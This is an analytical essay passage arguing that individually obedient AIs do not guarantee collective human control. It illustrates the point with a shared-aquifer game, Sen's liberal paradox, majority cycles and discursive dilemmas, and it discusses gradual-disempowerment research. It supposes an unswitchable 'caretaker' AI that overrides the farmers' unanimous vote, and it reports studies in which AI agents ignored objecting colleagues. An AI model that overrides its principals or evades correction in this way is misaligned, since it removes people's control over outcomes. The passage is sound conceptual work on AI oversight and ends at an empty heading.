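# When control of each AI by its principal adds up to collective human control

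## The inference from obedient AIs to human control

Economists and lawyers call a party who acts on behalf of another the agent, and the party it acts for the principal. A client is the principal of her broker, and shareholders are the principals of a company's managers. Most of the trouble in such arrangements comes from agents with interests of their own, like a broker who trades too often because every trade earns a commission. People and organisations now also delegate work to AI systems, which may likewise pursue something other than what their principals want.

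An obedient AI competently does what its principal intends. Researchers call such a system "intent-aligned". It follows the intention behind an instruction rather than the literal wording, so if a farmer asks it to lower her water bill, it does not let the crop die. A principal with an obedient AI has individual control, meaning control over what her own AI does. Nobody can yet guarantee this kind of obedience, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a position paper from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that no general guarantee is available for systems in open-ended use.

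But suppose that every advanced AI were obedient. It would then be tempting to reason like this:

1. Every advanced AI has a principal, who is either a person or an organisation that people run.
2. Every advanced AI does what its principal intends.
3. Therefore people together control the outcomes that AIs bring about.

The conclusion is about collective control, which the people concerned have when the outcome depends on what they jointly intend. If they had jointly intended something different, the outcome would have been different. An outcome that would have happened whatever they wanted is not under their collective control, even if it happens to please everyone.

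The argument above is invalid if there is even one case in which its premises are all true and its conclusion is false. Shared groundwater is such a case.

### Ten farmers and one aquifer

Ten farmers irrigate from a single aquifer, a layer of water-bearing rock that runs under all their land. Each has an obedient AI that operates her pumps, and each AI can pump moderately or heavily. Heavy pumping earns the farmer who does it an extra $5,000 a season. It also lowers the water table, so that all ten wells must lift water from deeper down, which costs every farmer $1,000, the heavy pumper included. (The figures are invented.)

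Each farmer intends her farm to do as well as it can. Her AI works out that pumping heavily brings in an extra $5,000 and costs her $1,000 in damage, a gain of $4,000 whatever the other nine do, so it pumps heavily. The other nine AIs make the same calculation, and each farm gains $5,000 from its own extra pumping but loses $10,000 to the damage from all ten. Every farmer ends the season $5,000 worse off than if all ten had pumped moderately.

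Economists would call this a game, a situation in which several parties choose and what each one gets depends on the choices of all. Heavy pumping by all ten farmers is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Heavy pumping by all fails that test, because moderate pumping by all would leave every farmer richer. The cause is an externality, an effect on others that the person choosing neither bears nor pays for. Of the $10,000 of damage that one heavy pumper does, $9,000 falls on the neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that perhaps none of the players intended.

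Both premises of the inference are true of the ten farmers, since every AI has a principal and none has disobeyed. The conclusion is still false, because the water level does not depend on what the farmers jointly want. Suppose electricity becomes more expensive and the damage from each heavy pumper rises to $4,000 per farm. Heavy pumping by all ten now leaves each farm $35,000 worse off than restraint would, so the farmers have much more reason to want restraint. Yet each AI can still gain its farmer $1,000 by pumping heavily, and the water falls as before. In general, if one heavy pumper costs each farm *c* thousand dollars, pumping heavily benefits an individual farm when *c* is below 5, and heavy pumping by all ten hurts every farm when *c* is above 0.5. Between those values, ten obedient AIs produce a result that all ten principals would reject.

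Even an AI that really served its farmer could not save the aquifer alone, because it controls only one farm's pumps. In the original version of the example, if her AI alone holds back, she gives up $4,000, each neighbour saves $1,000, and the other nine farms go on pumping. Her AI may well be able to strike a deal with the other nine, but an AI can be obedient without being able to reach and enforce such a deal, so that ability is a further premise.

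Another reply is that the AIs cannot have been obedient, since nobody intended the wells to run low. Großmann makes the good point that if every harmful or unwelcome result counts as evidence of misalignment, then "misalignment" can explain any failure and can't be tested. The intention has to be fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time. By that standard, the ten AIs were obedient.

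### Why the step from parts to whole fails

The inference commits the fallacy of composition, which is concluding that a whole has some property because all its parts have it. The fallacy is hard to spot because the same step is often valid. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division* gives the example of a chair. If all its parts are wooden, the chair is wooden, but it may be expensive even if all its parts are cheap, as a Rietveld design chair is.

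They trace the difference to two features of the property. The first is whether it is absolute or relative. "Wooden" is absolute because anyone can check it without comparing the thing to anything else, whereas "cheap" is relative to a standard, which differs between a chair leg and a chair. The second is whether the property depends on structure. Green peas make a green heap however they are arranged, but edible ingredients make an edible meal only if somebody combines them properly. Combining parts can also remove a property, as when sodium and chlorine, which are both poisonous, form table salt. On this account, a property passes from parts to whole only when it is both absolute and independent of structure.

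Human control of the whole is judged by a different standard from control of the parts, and it depends on how the parts fit together. A farmer controls her pump if it runs as she intends, but the farmers control the aquifer only if its level responds to all ten of them at once. The same ten farmers with the same ten AIs would have all the control they could want if each drew on her own pond. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst add that the error is easiest to miss when people use one word for both the property of the parts and the property of the whole. People use "control" in this way. In their example of a cabinet, which is very close to the present case, every minister may be resolute, but the cabinet cannot make up its mind if the ministers want different things. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy*, a teaching page on logic, gives a mechanical version, in which every part of a machine works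 as intended but the machine does not run, because the parts do not belong together or somebody assembled them wrongly.

### Premises that would repair the inference

An invalid argument may still be a good one with a premise left unstated. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst accept an argument if spelling out its unstated premises would make it valid. The inference from obedient AIs to human control becomes valid if we add the premise "if every AI obeys its principal, people together control the outcomes", but that premise only restates the inference. A useful premise would be a claim about the structure that we could check without already knowing whether people together control the outcomes.

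The structure at issue is the outcome function, the rule that turns everybody's actions, taken together, into a result. If there are *n* principals and their AIs take actions a₁ to aₙ, the result is g(a₁, …, aₙ). Obedience guarantees that each action is the one its principal intends. It says nothing about g. It also leaves open who is missing from the list of principals, and whether people learn about results in time to change their minds. The candidate premises address these gaps:

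1. The outcome is separable, meaning that it consists of parts and one principal's actions alone fix each part.
2. The outcome is responsive: had the people concerned jointly intended something else, something else would have happened.
3. There is no strategic interdependence, so what one principal's AI can achieve does not depend on what other principals' AIs do.
4. There are no externalities, because each principal bears or pays for all the effects of her choices.
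5. Coupling is loose, so that disturbances die down before actors' responses to one another can spread them.
6. The information structure (who observes what, and when) gives the various decision makers enough knowledge between them to steer the result.
7. There is no common agency, in which several principals try to direct the same agent, or else the principals who share an AI want the same thing from it.
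8. There are no unrepresented parties: everyone whom the outcome affects has an AI acting for them.
9. Where principals' aims collide, their AIs can find a bargain that all of them prefer, and can make it binding.
10. The response delay, the time between a change in the world and the moment people's correction takes effect, is short compared with the speed of events.
11. Institutions exist that can hold every principal to a joint decision and that themselves remain answerable to people.

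The premises overlap, but separability does not rule out externalities. For example, a farmer may have sole say over an oak on her land, but felling it still removes shade from her neighbour's yard.

More important, a set of conditions can be sufficient for control even though none of them is necessary. If each farmer has a private pond that nobody else uses or cares about, obedience is enough, with no agreement of any kind. If the farmers share the aquifer but set a binding limit on pumping together each year and can enforce it, they control the water table even though the outcome is not separable. Neither the ponds nor the limit is necessary, because the farmers can control their water with only one of them.

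Responsiveness, by contrast, is necessary for collective control because it is half of what the term means. If the water level would be the same whatever the farmers jointly wanted, they do not control it. But adding responsiveness as a premise does little to repair the inference, because it assumes a good part of the conclusion.

Confusing necessary conditions with sufficient ones leads to two errors. The first is concluding that control is lost because a sufficient condition fails, for instance because the farms share an aquifer. The second is concluding that control is secure because a necessary condition holds. Collective control does not strictly require even that every AI obey its principal. An irrigation district with a shut-off valve on each well could hold the water table steady even if one AI ignored its farmer.

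### Who disputes the inference and who defends it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to keep people from losing influence, since economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed human labour and thought.

Großmann argues more generally that alignment does not compose. Showing that a model is aligned justifies releasing it only if the model stays aligned when it interacts with other aligned models. If a group of aligned models needs its own test, the guarantee for each model does not extend to the group. A group that passes its test will then interact with people, institutions and shifting incentives, which raises the same question again. Großmann concludes that somebody has to re-establish alignment at each level of organisation.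 The argument shows that a guarantee at one level is no guarantee at the next, but not that alignment can never carry over. Großmann's more careful wording is that alignment does not *generally* compose, which means that the inference needs extra premises.

Some recent experiments point in the same direction. De Marzo and colleagues, in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), studied populations of AI agents that each held to a default position when questioned alone. Pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite position, and the agents stayed there even after the manipulators were gone. Shen and colleagues, in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), compared single agents with organisations in which a manager agent split up the work. In simulated consultancy projects, agents with a broad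 role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. The narrow agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, and then left those colleagues off later emails. Shen and colleagues conclude that an organisation of aligned agents is aligned only if its designers build the division of labour and the coordination to keep it so, which is again a conditional claim. Großmann also cites Bajaj and colleagues, who found that changing only one feature of a group's structure, the order in which agents interact, can substantially alter what the agents collectively decide.

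Großmann concedes that the studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them established that its agents were perfectly aligned before they began to interact. The studies are even further from testing whether obedient AIs leave humans in control. In the conformity experiment, "aligned" means sticking to one's own default position, so an agent that gives in to the group is no longer aligned, and the premise that each AI is obedient fails along with the conclusion that humans are in control. Shen and colleagues scored ethics, and a principal who cared only about business goals might call their organisations excellently obedient, since they reached those goals more effectively than single agents did. The experiments are a good reason to distrust tests that examine one model at a time, but the case against inferring human control from obedient AIs rests on examples like the aquifer,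 where control fails even though every AI is stipulated to be completely obedient.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, holds that the convincing routes to disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. It argues that the people at the top of states and AI companies would want to keep their power, and that aligned AIs would warn them of any threat to it and help them coordinate.

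The inference is not strictly valid. According to the notes, there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved, with a rough guess that these are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The notes therefore add premises (few decisive actors, repeated dealings between them, honest advice on request) and give reasons to expect them to hold. They also draw a weaker conclusion, that humans are in control, which would be true even if a few dozen officials and executives steered everything and most of the people affected had no control. Similarly, a farmer who bought out her nine neighbours would have every reason to look after the aquifer, though the neighbours would no longer have a say in it.

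## Separable outcomes: the case where the inference holds

When the outcome is fully separable, as it is when each of the ten farmers has her own pond, we can validly infer human control from the AIs' obedience.

In terms of the outcome function g, an outcome is fully separable if it meets three conditions:

- The result is a list with one part for each principal: g(a₁, …, aₙ) = (x₁, …, xₙ).
- Each part depends only on its owner's action, so that xᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ).
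- Each principal cares only about her own part.

The definition assumes that any action of one principal can be combined with any actions of the others. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, uses almost the same conditions under the name "independence". In that model, each person can alter only her own world, and her wellbeing depends only on that world. Parikh adds that the real world is not like this. When Aditi walks to an ice cream shop, she enjoys the ice cream, but her mother worries about where she is.

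### Why obedience is enough

Suppose every AI is obedient. Each principal picks the part xᵢ she likes best among those her AI can produce, and her AI takes an action aᵢ for which gᵢ(aᵢ) = xᵢ. The result is (x₁, …, xₙ), so everyone gets what she chose.

The result is also Pareto-efficient. If the AIs could have produced another result (y₁, …, yₙ), then principal i's AI could have produced yᵢ whatever the others did, because nobody else's action affects that part. She picked xᵢ as the best option, so she does not prefer yᵢ, and because she cares only about her own part, she does not prefer the other result as a whole. The same is true of every principal, so no other result the AIs could have produced is better for anyone.

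Finally, the outcome depends on what the principals want. If principal i had wanted yᵢ, her AI would have produced yᵢ without changing the other parts of the outcome. If the principals had wanted (y₁, …, yₙ), they would have got it. So in this case the AIs' obedience is enough to give the principals collective control.

The AIs need not negotiate, trust one another or even know that the others exist. The proof of efficiency assumes that people choose well, since a farmer who stocks her pond with the wrong fish gets what she chose but not the best she could have had. Efficiency also does not imply fairness. The result is Pareto-efficient even if one farmer has a puddle and another a lake, because moving water from the lake to the puddle would affect somebody else's part, and the definition excludes such actions.

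### Totals that nobody sets

Now suppose the result is a sum of individual contributions. Total carbon emissions are one example, and the strain on the aquifer is another, since it depends on how many of the ten farms pump heavily. Nobody sets the total, because each principal sets only her own contribution.

Game theory offers a way to describe how much control this leaves. In *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, Peleg (1998) calls a group "effective" for a set of outcomes if it can force the outcome into that set, whatever everyone else does. With private ponds, each farmer alone can force her own pond to any level. On the shared aquifer, a farmer alone can guarantee only that at least one farm pumps heavily, or that at most nine do. If *k* of the ten farmers act together and *j* of them pump heavily, the total number of heavy pumpers will be between *j* and *j* + 10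 − *k*. Seven farmers who all hold back can therefore guarantee that at most three farms pump heavily, but only all ten together can fix the exact number. The whole group has as much control as it would have over ten ponds, but a single member has little, and her share shrinks as the group grows.

In a sum, each action adds the same amount whatever the others do, so a farmer's AI can work out what her pumping does to the water table without predicting what her neighbours will do. Parikh warns against treating a small effect as zero, using the example of a beer advertisement in a subway station. The advertisement has a tiny effect on each passenger, but the company pays for it because so many see it.

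### Effects that depend on other people's actions

Votes in an election add up, but one more vote changes who wins only if the other votes are almost evenly split. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 44,000 voters each tossed a fair coin, the chance of an exactly even split would be about 1 in 260. Parikh uses a wrong formula and puts the chance at practically zero. Whatever the chance of a tie, a vote's effect depends on how other people vote, unlike a farmer's contribution to the total.

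Sometimes one person's action is possible only if somebody else acts too. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) describes a traditional town where only men propose. Ann can stay single, marry Edwin or marry the Judge, and each man can propose to her or stay single. These options give twelve combinations, but only eight can happen, because Ann cannot marry a man who has not proposed. Her AI can pass on her acceptance, but it cannot make a man propose. Gotoh and colleagues call such outcomes indecomposable. They contrast them with the colour of each person's shirt, where any combination can occur.

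### Caring about other people's parts

Outcomes can be separable without being private. Shirts look like a safe case for separability, because what each person wears depends only on what that person puts on. In another example from Gotoh and colleagues, a smoker and a non-smoker share a public space. The smoker can smoke or not, the non-smoker can consent or not, and all four combinations are possible. Yet few people would leave the decision to the smoker alone, because the non-smoker cares about what the smoker does as well as what she does herself.

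Even choosing one's own shirt can cause problems if people care about what others wear. Peleg considers two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. If they have preferences about both people's shirts, their choices can have the structure of any two-player game with two options each. Suppose that each prefers to wear white, but cares more that the other wears blue. Each wears white whatever the other does, so both end up in white, although both would prefer that they both wore blue. The ten farmers face a larger version of this prisoner's dilemma.

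In the proof above, only the step to Pareto-efficiency relied on people caring just about their own part of the outcome. Without that assumption, each person in the example still gets the shirt she chose, and choosing differently would still change the result. But if two obedient AIs dressed their principals, both principals would like the outcome less than another they could have had.

### Sen's liberal paradox

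The economist Amartya Sen turned this kind of conflict into a theorem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He starts from the objection that majority rule is illiberal. Whether you sleep on your back or on your belly should be up to you, even if most of your neighbours have strong views about it. A society that respects this must let a person decide between at least some pairs of outcomes, x and y, that differ only in her private affairs. As Pattanaik and Xu (2006) explain in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, this means that if she prefers x to y, society must never choose y when x is available.

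The standard example has two people, called Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it.

| | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
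| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Whether to read a book is a private matter. Lewd therefore has the right to choose between reading it and nobody reading it, and uses that right to eliminate "nobody reads". Prude has the same right and uses it to eliminate "Prude reads". That leaves "Lewd reads", but both prefer "Prude reads" to it, so a society that respects unanimous preferences must reject it too and has no options left. Sen proved that if a social choice rule works for every possible set of preferences, it cannot both give even two people one such right each and always respect unanimous preferences.

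The book is not a clean test of separability because, as Parikh points out, at most one of Lewd and Prude can read it. Pattanaik and Xu treat the example as a planner's problem of allocating a single object, rather than as two private decisions. But a second copy would not remove the conflict, because each cares about what the other reads. Suppose that Lewd values reading the book at 1 and Prude's reading it at 2, while Prude values reading it at −1 and Lewd's reading it at −2. (The numbers are invented, but they fit the table.) With a copy each, Lewd reads and Prude does not, which is worth 1 to Lewd and −2 to Prude. If only Prude read, it would be worth 2 to Lewd and −1 to Prude. Both would gain, but neither has any reason to change alone.

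One response is to discount such meddlesome preferences. John Stuart Mill held that people may do as they please if they do not damage other people's interests, and that merely disliking what someone does is not damage. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, formalises this principle and finds it closer to unanimity than Mill thought. If people's preferences are based on their own and others' interests, then under some further conditions Mill's principle permits exactly those changes that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes. The two standards are likely to differ where preferences have little to do with anyone's interests, as with Prude's horror at Lewd's reading. Discounting her horror may be right, but it does not give Lewd and Prude collective control, because they still agree on an outcome that they do not get.

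Hoping that people do not have such preferences is little comfort to anyone who wants freedom to be secure whatever other people want. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends Sen's paradox to the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting the range of preferences does not easily avoid the paradox there.

### Gibbard's waivable rights

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 that a right is something its holder can bargain away. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, formally restates Gibbard's rule for when the holder gives up a right. A person with a right to x over y waives it if insisting on x would let the others bring about a third outcome z that she likes no better than y. The others may do this by using their own rights or by moving to something everybody prefers.

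Prude has a right to "nobody reads" over "Prude reads". But if she exercises it, Lewd will use his own right and read the book, which Prude likes less than reading it herself. Prude therefore waives her right. Lewd has no reason to waive his, since the book going unread is the worst outcome for him. So Prude reads the book, which both of them prefer to Lewd reading it.

Karni objects that people can profit from lying under this rule. In an example that goes back to Gibbard, Edwin most wants to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry a judge. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If she admits this, Edwin uses his right and they both stay single. If she pretends to prefer the judge to staying single, Edwin waives his right and marries her.

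Karni also proves that an option nobody takes can affect the result. If the judge leaves town, Angelina can no longer threaten to marry him, and Edwin stays single. This is a problem for anyone who takes the chosen outcome to be the just one, since what is just should hardly depend on whether the judge is in town. It is less of a problem if the outcome is only a bargain, because what people can get in a bargain depends on their alternatives.

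A bargain also has to hold. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, illustrate this with a mine owner who wants her workers in church. An unemployed worker would rather not go, but would do so if that was the price of a job. The owner would rather not employ him, but would do so if that got him to church. Both prefer a deal in which he works and attends to the present situation, in which he does neither. If he can sign away his freedom of worship, they will make the deal. If that freedom is inalienable, the owner foresees that he will stop attending once he has the job, so she does not hire him, and both are worse off. (The example assumes that she cannot dismiss him without his consent.)

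The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's version of the waiver solution guarantees Pareto-efficient outcomes, but McQuillin and Sugden point out that it assumes agreements bind everything their parties do afterwards. Such agreements can also harm the people who make them. In a mining town with one employer, a worker who can sign away any right may have to sign away control over much of his private life to get a job.

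### Rights as permitted actions

Gärdenfors, Robert Nozick, Robert Sugden and others reply to Sen by changing the definition of a right. On their account, a right is a set of actions that its holder may take, and the outcome is whatever everyone's actions together produce. Formally, this is a game form, which is a game without the players' preferences.

Pattanaik and Xu give an example that favours this definition. Two people each choose between a white shirt and a blue one at the same time. Person 1 wants the shirts to match, person 2 wants them to differ, and neither knows what the other wants. Each plays safe by choosing the shirt whose worst case is less bad, and both choose white. By Sen's definition, society has violated person 2's right, because person 2 would rather have worn blue and the two outcomes differ only in person 2's own shirt, but nobody stopped person 2 from wearing blue.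 Gibbard also discovered that when one person wants to match and the other wants to differ, every combination of shirts violates somebody's right in Sen's sense, even without any appeal to unanimity.

Defining rights as permitted actions also fits individual control better, since an obedient AI gives its principal control only over what that AI does. But the new definition does not remove the paradox. Gotoh and colleagues report that Pattanaik and others proved several versions of it for game forms. For example, two people can each fully exercise their right to choose what to wear and end up in white when both would rather be in blue. Sen replied in 1992 that somebody must still decide which actions to permit, and that arguing for any particular answer leads back to the question he had raised.

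Yoshihara (2005), in *Recent Development in Game Theoretic Analysis of Libertarian Rights*, is more hopeful and concludes that liberal values and Pareto-efficiency are generally compatible under game forms, because some game forms satisfy plausible liberal criteria and also have Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria. This result is useful to someone designing the rules, but people with obedient AIs may be living under a game form that nobody designed.

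### Four tasks for an AI

When an assistant keeps someone's private diary, the outcome is almost fully separable. The text depends only on what the diary's owner wants in it, and normally nobody else cares. Pattanaik and Xu list keeping a political diary among the things people should be free to do in their private lives. But governments may care a great deal about political diaries, and relatives about family ones. A diary also stops being private once its owner publishes it.

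An agent that applies for jobs controls which applications it sends but not who gets hired. Peleg makes the same point about the right to work in Israel, where young people may choose a profession but their earnings depend on competition with others who chose it. Suppose 100 people compete for 20 jobs and each sends 5 applications. If AIs let each of them send 50, employers will receive 5,000 applications instead of 500, but there will still be 20 jobs, so the average applicant's chance of getting one will still be 1 in 5.

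Whether a trading agent's outcome is separable depends largely on volume. If a saver's AI buys ten shares in a large company, the price barely moves, so for her purposes the outcome is almost separable. But if 100,000 agents react to the same news by selling ten shares each, a million shares come on to the market, and the price each seller gets depends on all the other sales. A sale also depends on someone being willing to buy, just as Ann's marriage depended on someone proposing.

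A political campaign agent is the example least like the diary. Its purpose is to change a result that everyone shares and many people care about, and its success depends on what rival campaigns do. Parikh observes that even a single vote both expresses the voter's view and dilutes the votes of people who disagree. An agent that brings a thousand extra supporters to the polls adds a thousand votes that each have both effects.

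### Whether delegation makes separability rarer

Delegating to an AI does not by itself make an outcome less separable. A diary is no less private when an AI writes it, and the ten farmers shared an aquifer before they had AIs. But AI lets people do more, and small effects on others add up. Outcomes in the job market and the stock market become less separable when agents make it easier to apply and trade, even if each agent does only what a person could have done by hand.

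AI also gives people new abilities, which may let them affect other people's lives more. Parikh complains that work on the capability approach, which judges wellbeing by what people are able to do, neglects these effects on others. Someone who learns to pick locks gains a capability, but householders are then in more danger. An AI that can piece together a stranger's habits from public records would be similar. It would also give people more reason to care about one another's private choices, since Prude can object to Lewd's reading a book only if she knows about it.

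Some changes make outcomes more separable. A family with one television has to agree on what to watch, but a family whose members each have an AI to find or make a film for them does not. A pupil with an AI tutor no longer has to learn at the pace of the class. Wider delegation will probably create many more small outcomes of this kind, where each person needs only their own AI's obedience. But prices, jobs, elections and shared resources were not separable to begin with, and more AI activity will probably make each person's results in these areas depend even more on what other people's AIs do.

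## Outcomes that respond to what people jointly intend

When people share an outcome, as the farmers share a water table, saying that they control it together can mean that they like the outcome, that they could bring about any outcome they chose if they acted together, or that the outcome would have been different if they had jointly intended something else. Often all three are true at once, so it takes an unusual case to distinguish them.

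### A caretaker that ignores votes

Suppose the ten farmers hand their pumps to a single caretaker AI, which nobody can then instruct or switch off. The caretaker is benevolent and very good at judging what pleases farmers. It holds the water table 20 metres below ground, and all ten are delighted. Every spring they vote on the water level and always choose 20 metres, so nobody minds that the caretaker ignores the vote.

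Then one spring they vote unanimously for 15 metres, so that an old marsh will flood again and the cranes will come back. They know that they will earn less. The caretaker calculates that they would miss the money more than they would enjoy the cranes, and leaves the water where it is. It may well be right, but the ten people do not control the water if they can't have the marsh they all voted for. They did not control it in earlier years either, because the caretaker would have overruled them then too.

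The caretaker responds to the farmers' tastes, since it would change the level if those tastes changed. A cruder caretaker might follow a fixed plan that happened to please everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the voting equivalent, an "imposed" rule, which gives the group the same ranking of the options whatever its members prefer. Following people's tastes is better than following a fixed plan. But an intention is a decision about what to do, and people often decide against what would please them most. A caretaker that attends only to tastes can therefore look after the farmers well without responding to what they intend.

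A group may also lack control even if its members can together bring about any outcome. Without the caretaker, the farmers can together bring about any number of heavy pumpers, yet they end up with ten, which none of them wants. A group can also be in control and dislike the result. An irrigation district that votes for a generous pumping limit and enforces it is in control of its pumping, even if it runs short in the next drought.

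That leaves responsiveness, but requiring only that the outcome "would have been different" is too loose. Under an inverse majority rule, the option that most voters reject wins. The result depends on the votes but goes against what most voters want, unless they learn the rule and vote against the option they prefer. A tighter definition is that a group has collective control over a range of two or more outcomes if each would have come about had the group jointly intended it. The range can be narrow. For example, farmers can control the water table between 10 and 30 metres without controlling the rain.

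The definition also needs a joint intention that we can identify before anyone instructs her AI. Suppose jointly intending restraint meant that each farmer had told her AI to hold back. Then whenever the farmers jointly intended restraint, their ten obedient AIs would hold back, and the farmers would count as controlling the aquifer even while they drained it. So the joint intention has to be what the farmers have decided together, for instance by a show of hands. A farmer can vote for restraint and still leave her AI with instructions to make her farm do as well as it can, so the vote may or may not change how much water the farms pump.

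### What groups can force

Peleg's notion of an effective group gives a way to measure joint ability. An effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each group can force. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a group C can force a set X if its members have actions *a* such that, whatever actions *b* everyone else takes, the outcome g(*a*, *b*) is in X.

The abilities of separate groups add up, a property game theorists call superadditivity. If C can force X, D can force Y, and nobody belongs to both groups, then C and D together can force an outcome in both X and Y. Each group only has to do what it would have done alone, because C's actions put the outcome in X whatever anyone else does, and D's actions likewise put it in Y.

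If seven of the ten farmers on the aquifer hold back and two pump heavily, those nine together guarantee that there are two or three heavy pumpers, depending on what the tenth does. A group can also guarantee more than its members' separate guarantees imply. Each farmer who holds back guarantees that there are at most nine heavy pumpers. Ten such guarantees still imply only that there are at most nine, but if all ten farmers hold back, there are none.

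It follows that two separate groups can never force incompatible results. Sometimes neither group can force a useful result. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017), which uses software to check proofs about games, gives a two-player example in which one player cannot force the outcome to fall within a certain set and the other cannot prevent it from doing so. Similarly, if nine of the farmers want exactly three heavy pumpers, they cannot guarantee that number and the tenth cannot rule it out.

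If AIs give people new options and take none away, everyone acting together can bring about at least as much as before, because there are no outsiders to interfere. A smaller group may be able to guarantee less, because outsiders now have more ways to block its plans.

An effectivity function records whether a group has a combination of actions that would bring about an outcome. It contains no preferences or decisions, so it does not show whether people use that ability. Ten farmers who keep to a joint limit on pumping from an aquifer can have exactly the same effectivity function as ten who pump it dry.

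### Majorities that go round in circles

A group cannot get what it jointly intends if it has no joint intention. Suppose the irrigation district has money left over, and its three board members can use it to line a leaky canal, dig a basin that lets rainwater soak into the aquifer, or refund the farmers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Canal | Basin | Refund |
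| Sam | Basin | Refund | Canal |
| Tariq | Refund | Canal | Basin |

Rosa and Tariq prefer the canal to the basin. Rosa and Sam prefer the basin to the refund. Sam and Tariq prefer the refund to the canal. Whichever option the board chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet.

If the board votes on two options at a time, the order decides the result. If it votes first on the canal and the basin, the canal wins and then loses to the refund. If it starts with the basin and the refund, the basin wins and then loses to the canal. If it starts with the refund and the canal, the refund wins and then loses to the basin. So if everyone votes sincerely, a chair who sets the order can get any of the three.

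With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles become more common with more voters and options if every combination is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

Other ways of combining rankings have problems of their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can meet all of five conditions:

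- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent group ranking.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone does.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- It has no dictator.

The political scientist William Riker took this as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. Sen concluded, more mildly, that rankings contain too little information and that a good social choice may also need to consider, for example, how much each person stands to gain or lose.

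Majority cycles are also less likely on some questions than on others. Suppose the farmers are choosing a pumping limit, and each has a favourite limit and likes others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities then cannot form a cycle. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other limit. The farmers may therefore have a clear majority view about how much to pump even if their board has none about how to spend its money. Discussion may help people place options on a single scale in this way. Experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after group deliberation are consistent with this, though the evidence is still thin.

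### Reasons that point one way and verdicts the other

Groups can also fail to form a coherent view on yes-or-no questions. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

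| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for the sacrifice while all three reject the sacrifice itself. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. An AI instructed to do what the workers jointly intend could follow the majority judgments on the reasons and buy the guard, or follow the unanimous verdict and not buy it.

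They prove that the problem is not limited to majority voting. If a procedure accepts any combination of rational individual judgments, gives every member an equal say and treats every proposition alike, it cannot always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them. So a group that follows its members on every question will sometimes contradict itself.

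Contradictions can also build up over time. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If a majority then votes in September against cutting other spending, the party has a budget it can balance only by borrowing, even though all three votes were fair.

### Intentions that come from a procedure

Groups with conflicting preferences regularly make decisions. Their members can agree on a procedure and treat its result as what the group intends. List and Pettit describe several procedures that would work for the three workers. They could vote only on the reasons and accept what follows, which would lead them to buy the guard. They could give one person authority to resolve contradictions, subject to appeal. Or they could adopt only judgments that more than three quarters of them share. With three workers, this rule requires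 unanimity, so they would reject the sacrifice and take no view on the reasons.

This is a good reply to Riker, because collective control does not require a popular will that exists before anyone votes. If the board always puts the canal against the basin and then the winner against the refund, it will choose the refund. Sam, who wanted the basin, can still intend the district to do what it has decided. The result also still depends on the members, since the canal would win if Sam came to prefer it to the refund.

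This reply makes the joint intention depend partly on the rule. The same three people with the same opinions would choose the basin if they voted in a different order. Whoever picks the rule therefore has some control over the result, and if the members cannot change the rule, they have less control than it seems. Following the caretaker's fixed plan or obeying a dictator is also formally a procedure, but neither gives the members joint control.

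Elections and legislation are familiar procedures of this kind, but many groups have none. Job seekers in a city, for example, affect one another's chances but have no way to decide together how many applications each should send. Unless they happen to be unanimous, their AIs have no joint intention to carry out, however obedient the AIs are.

### Tracking people's reasons

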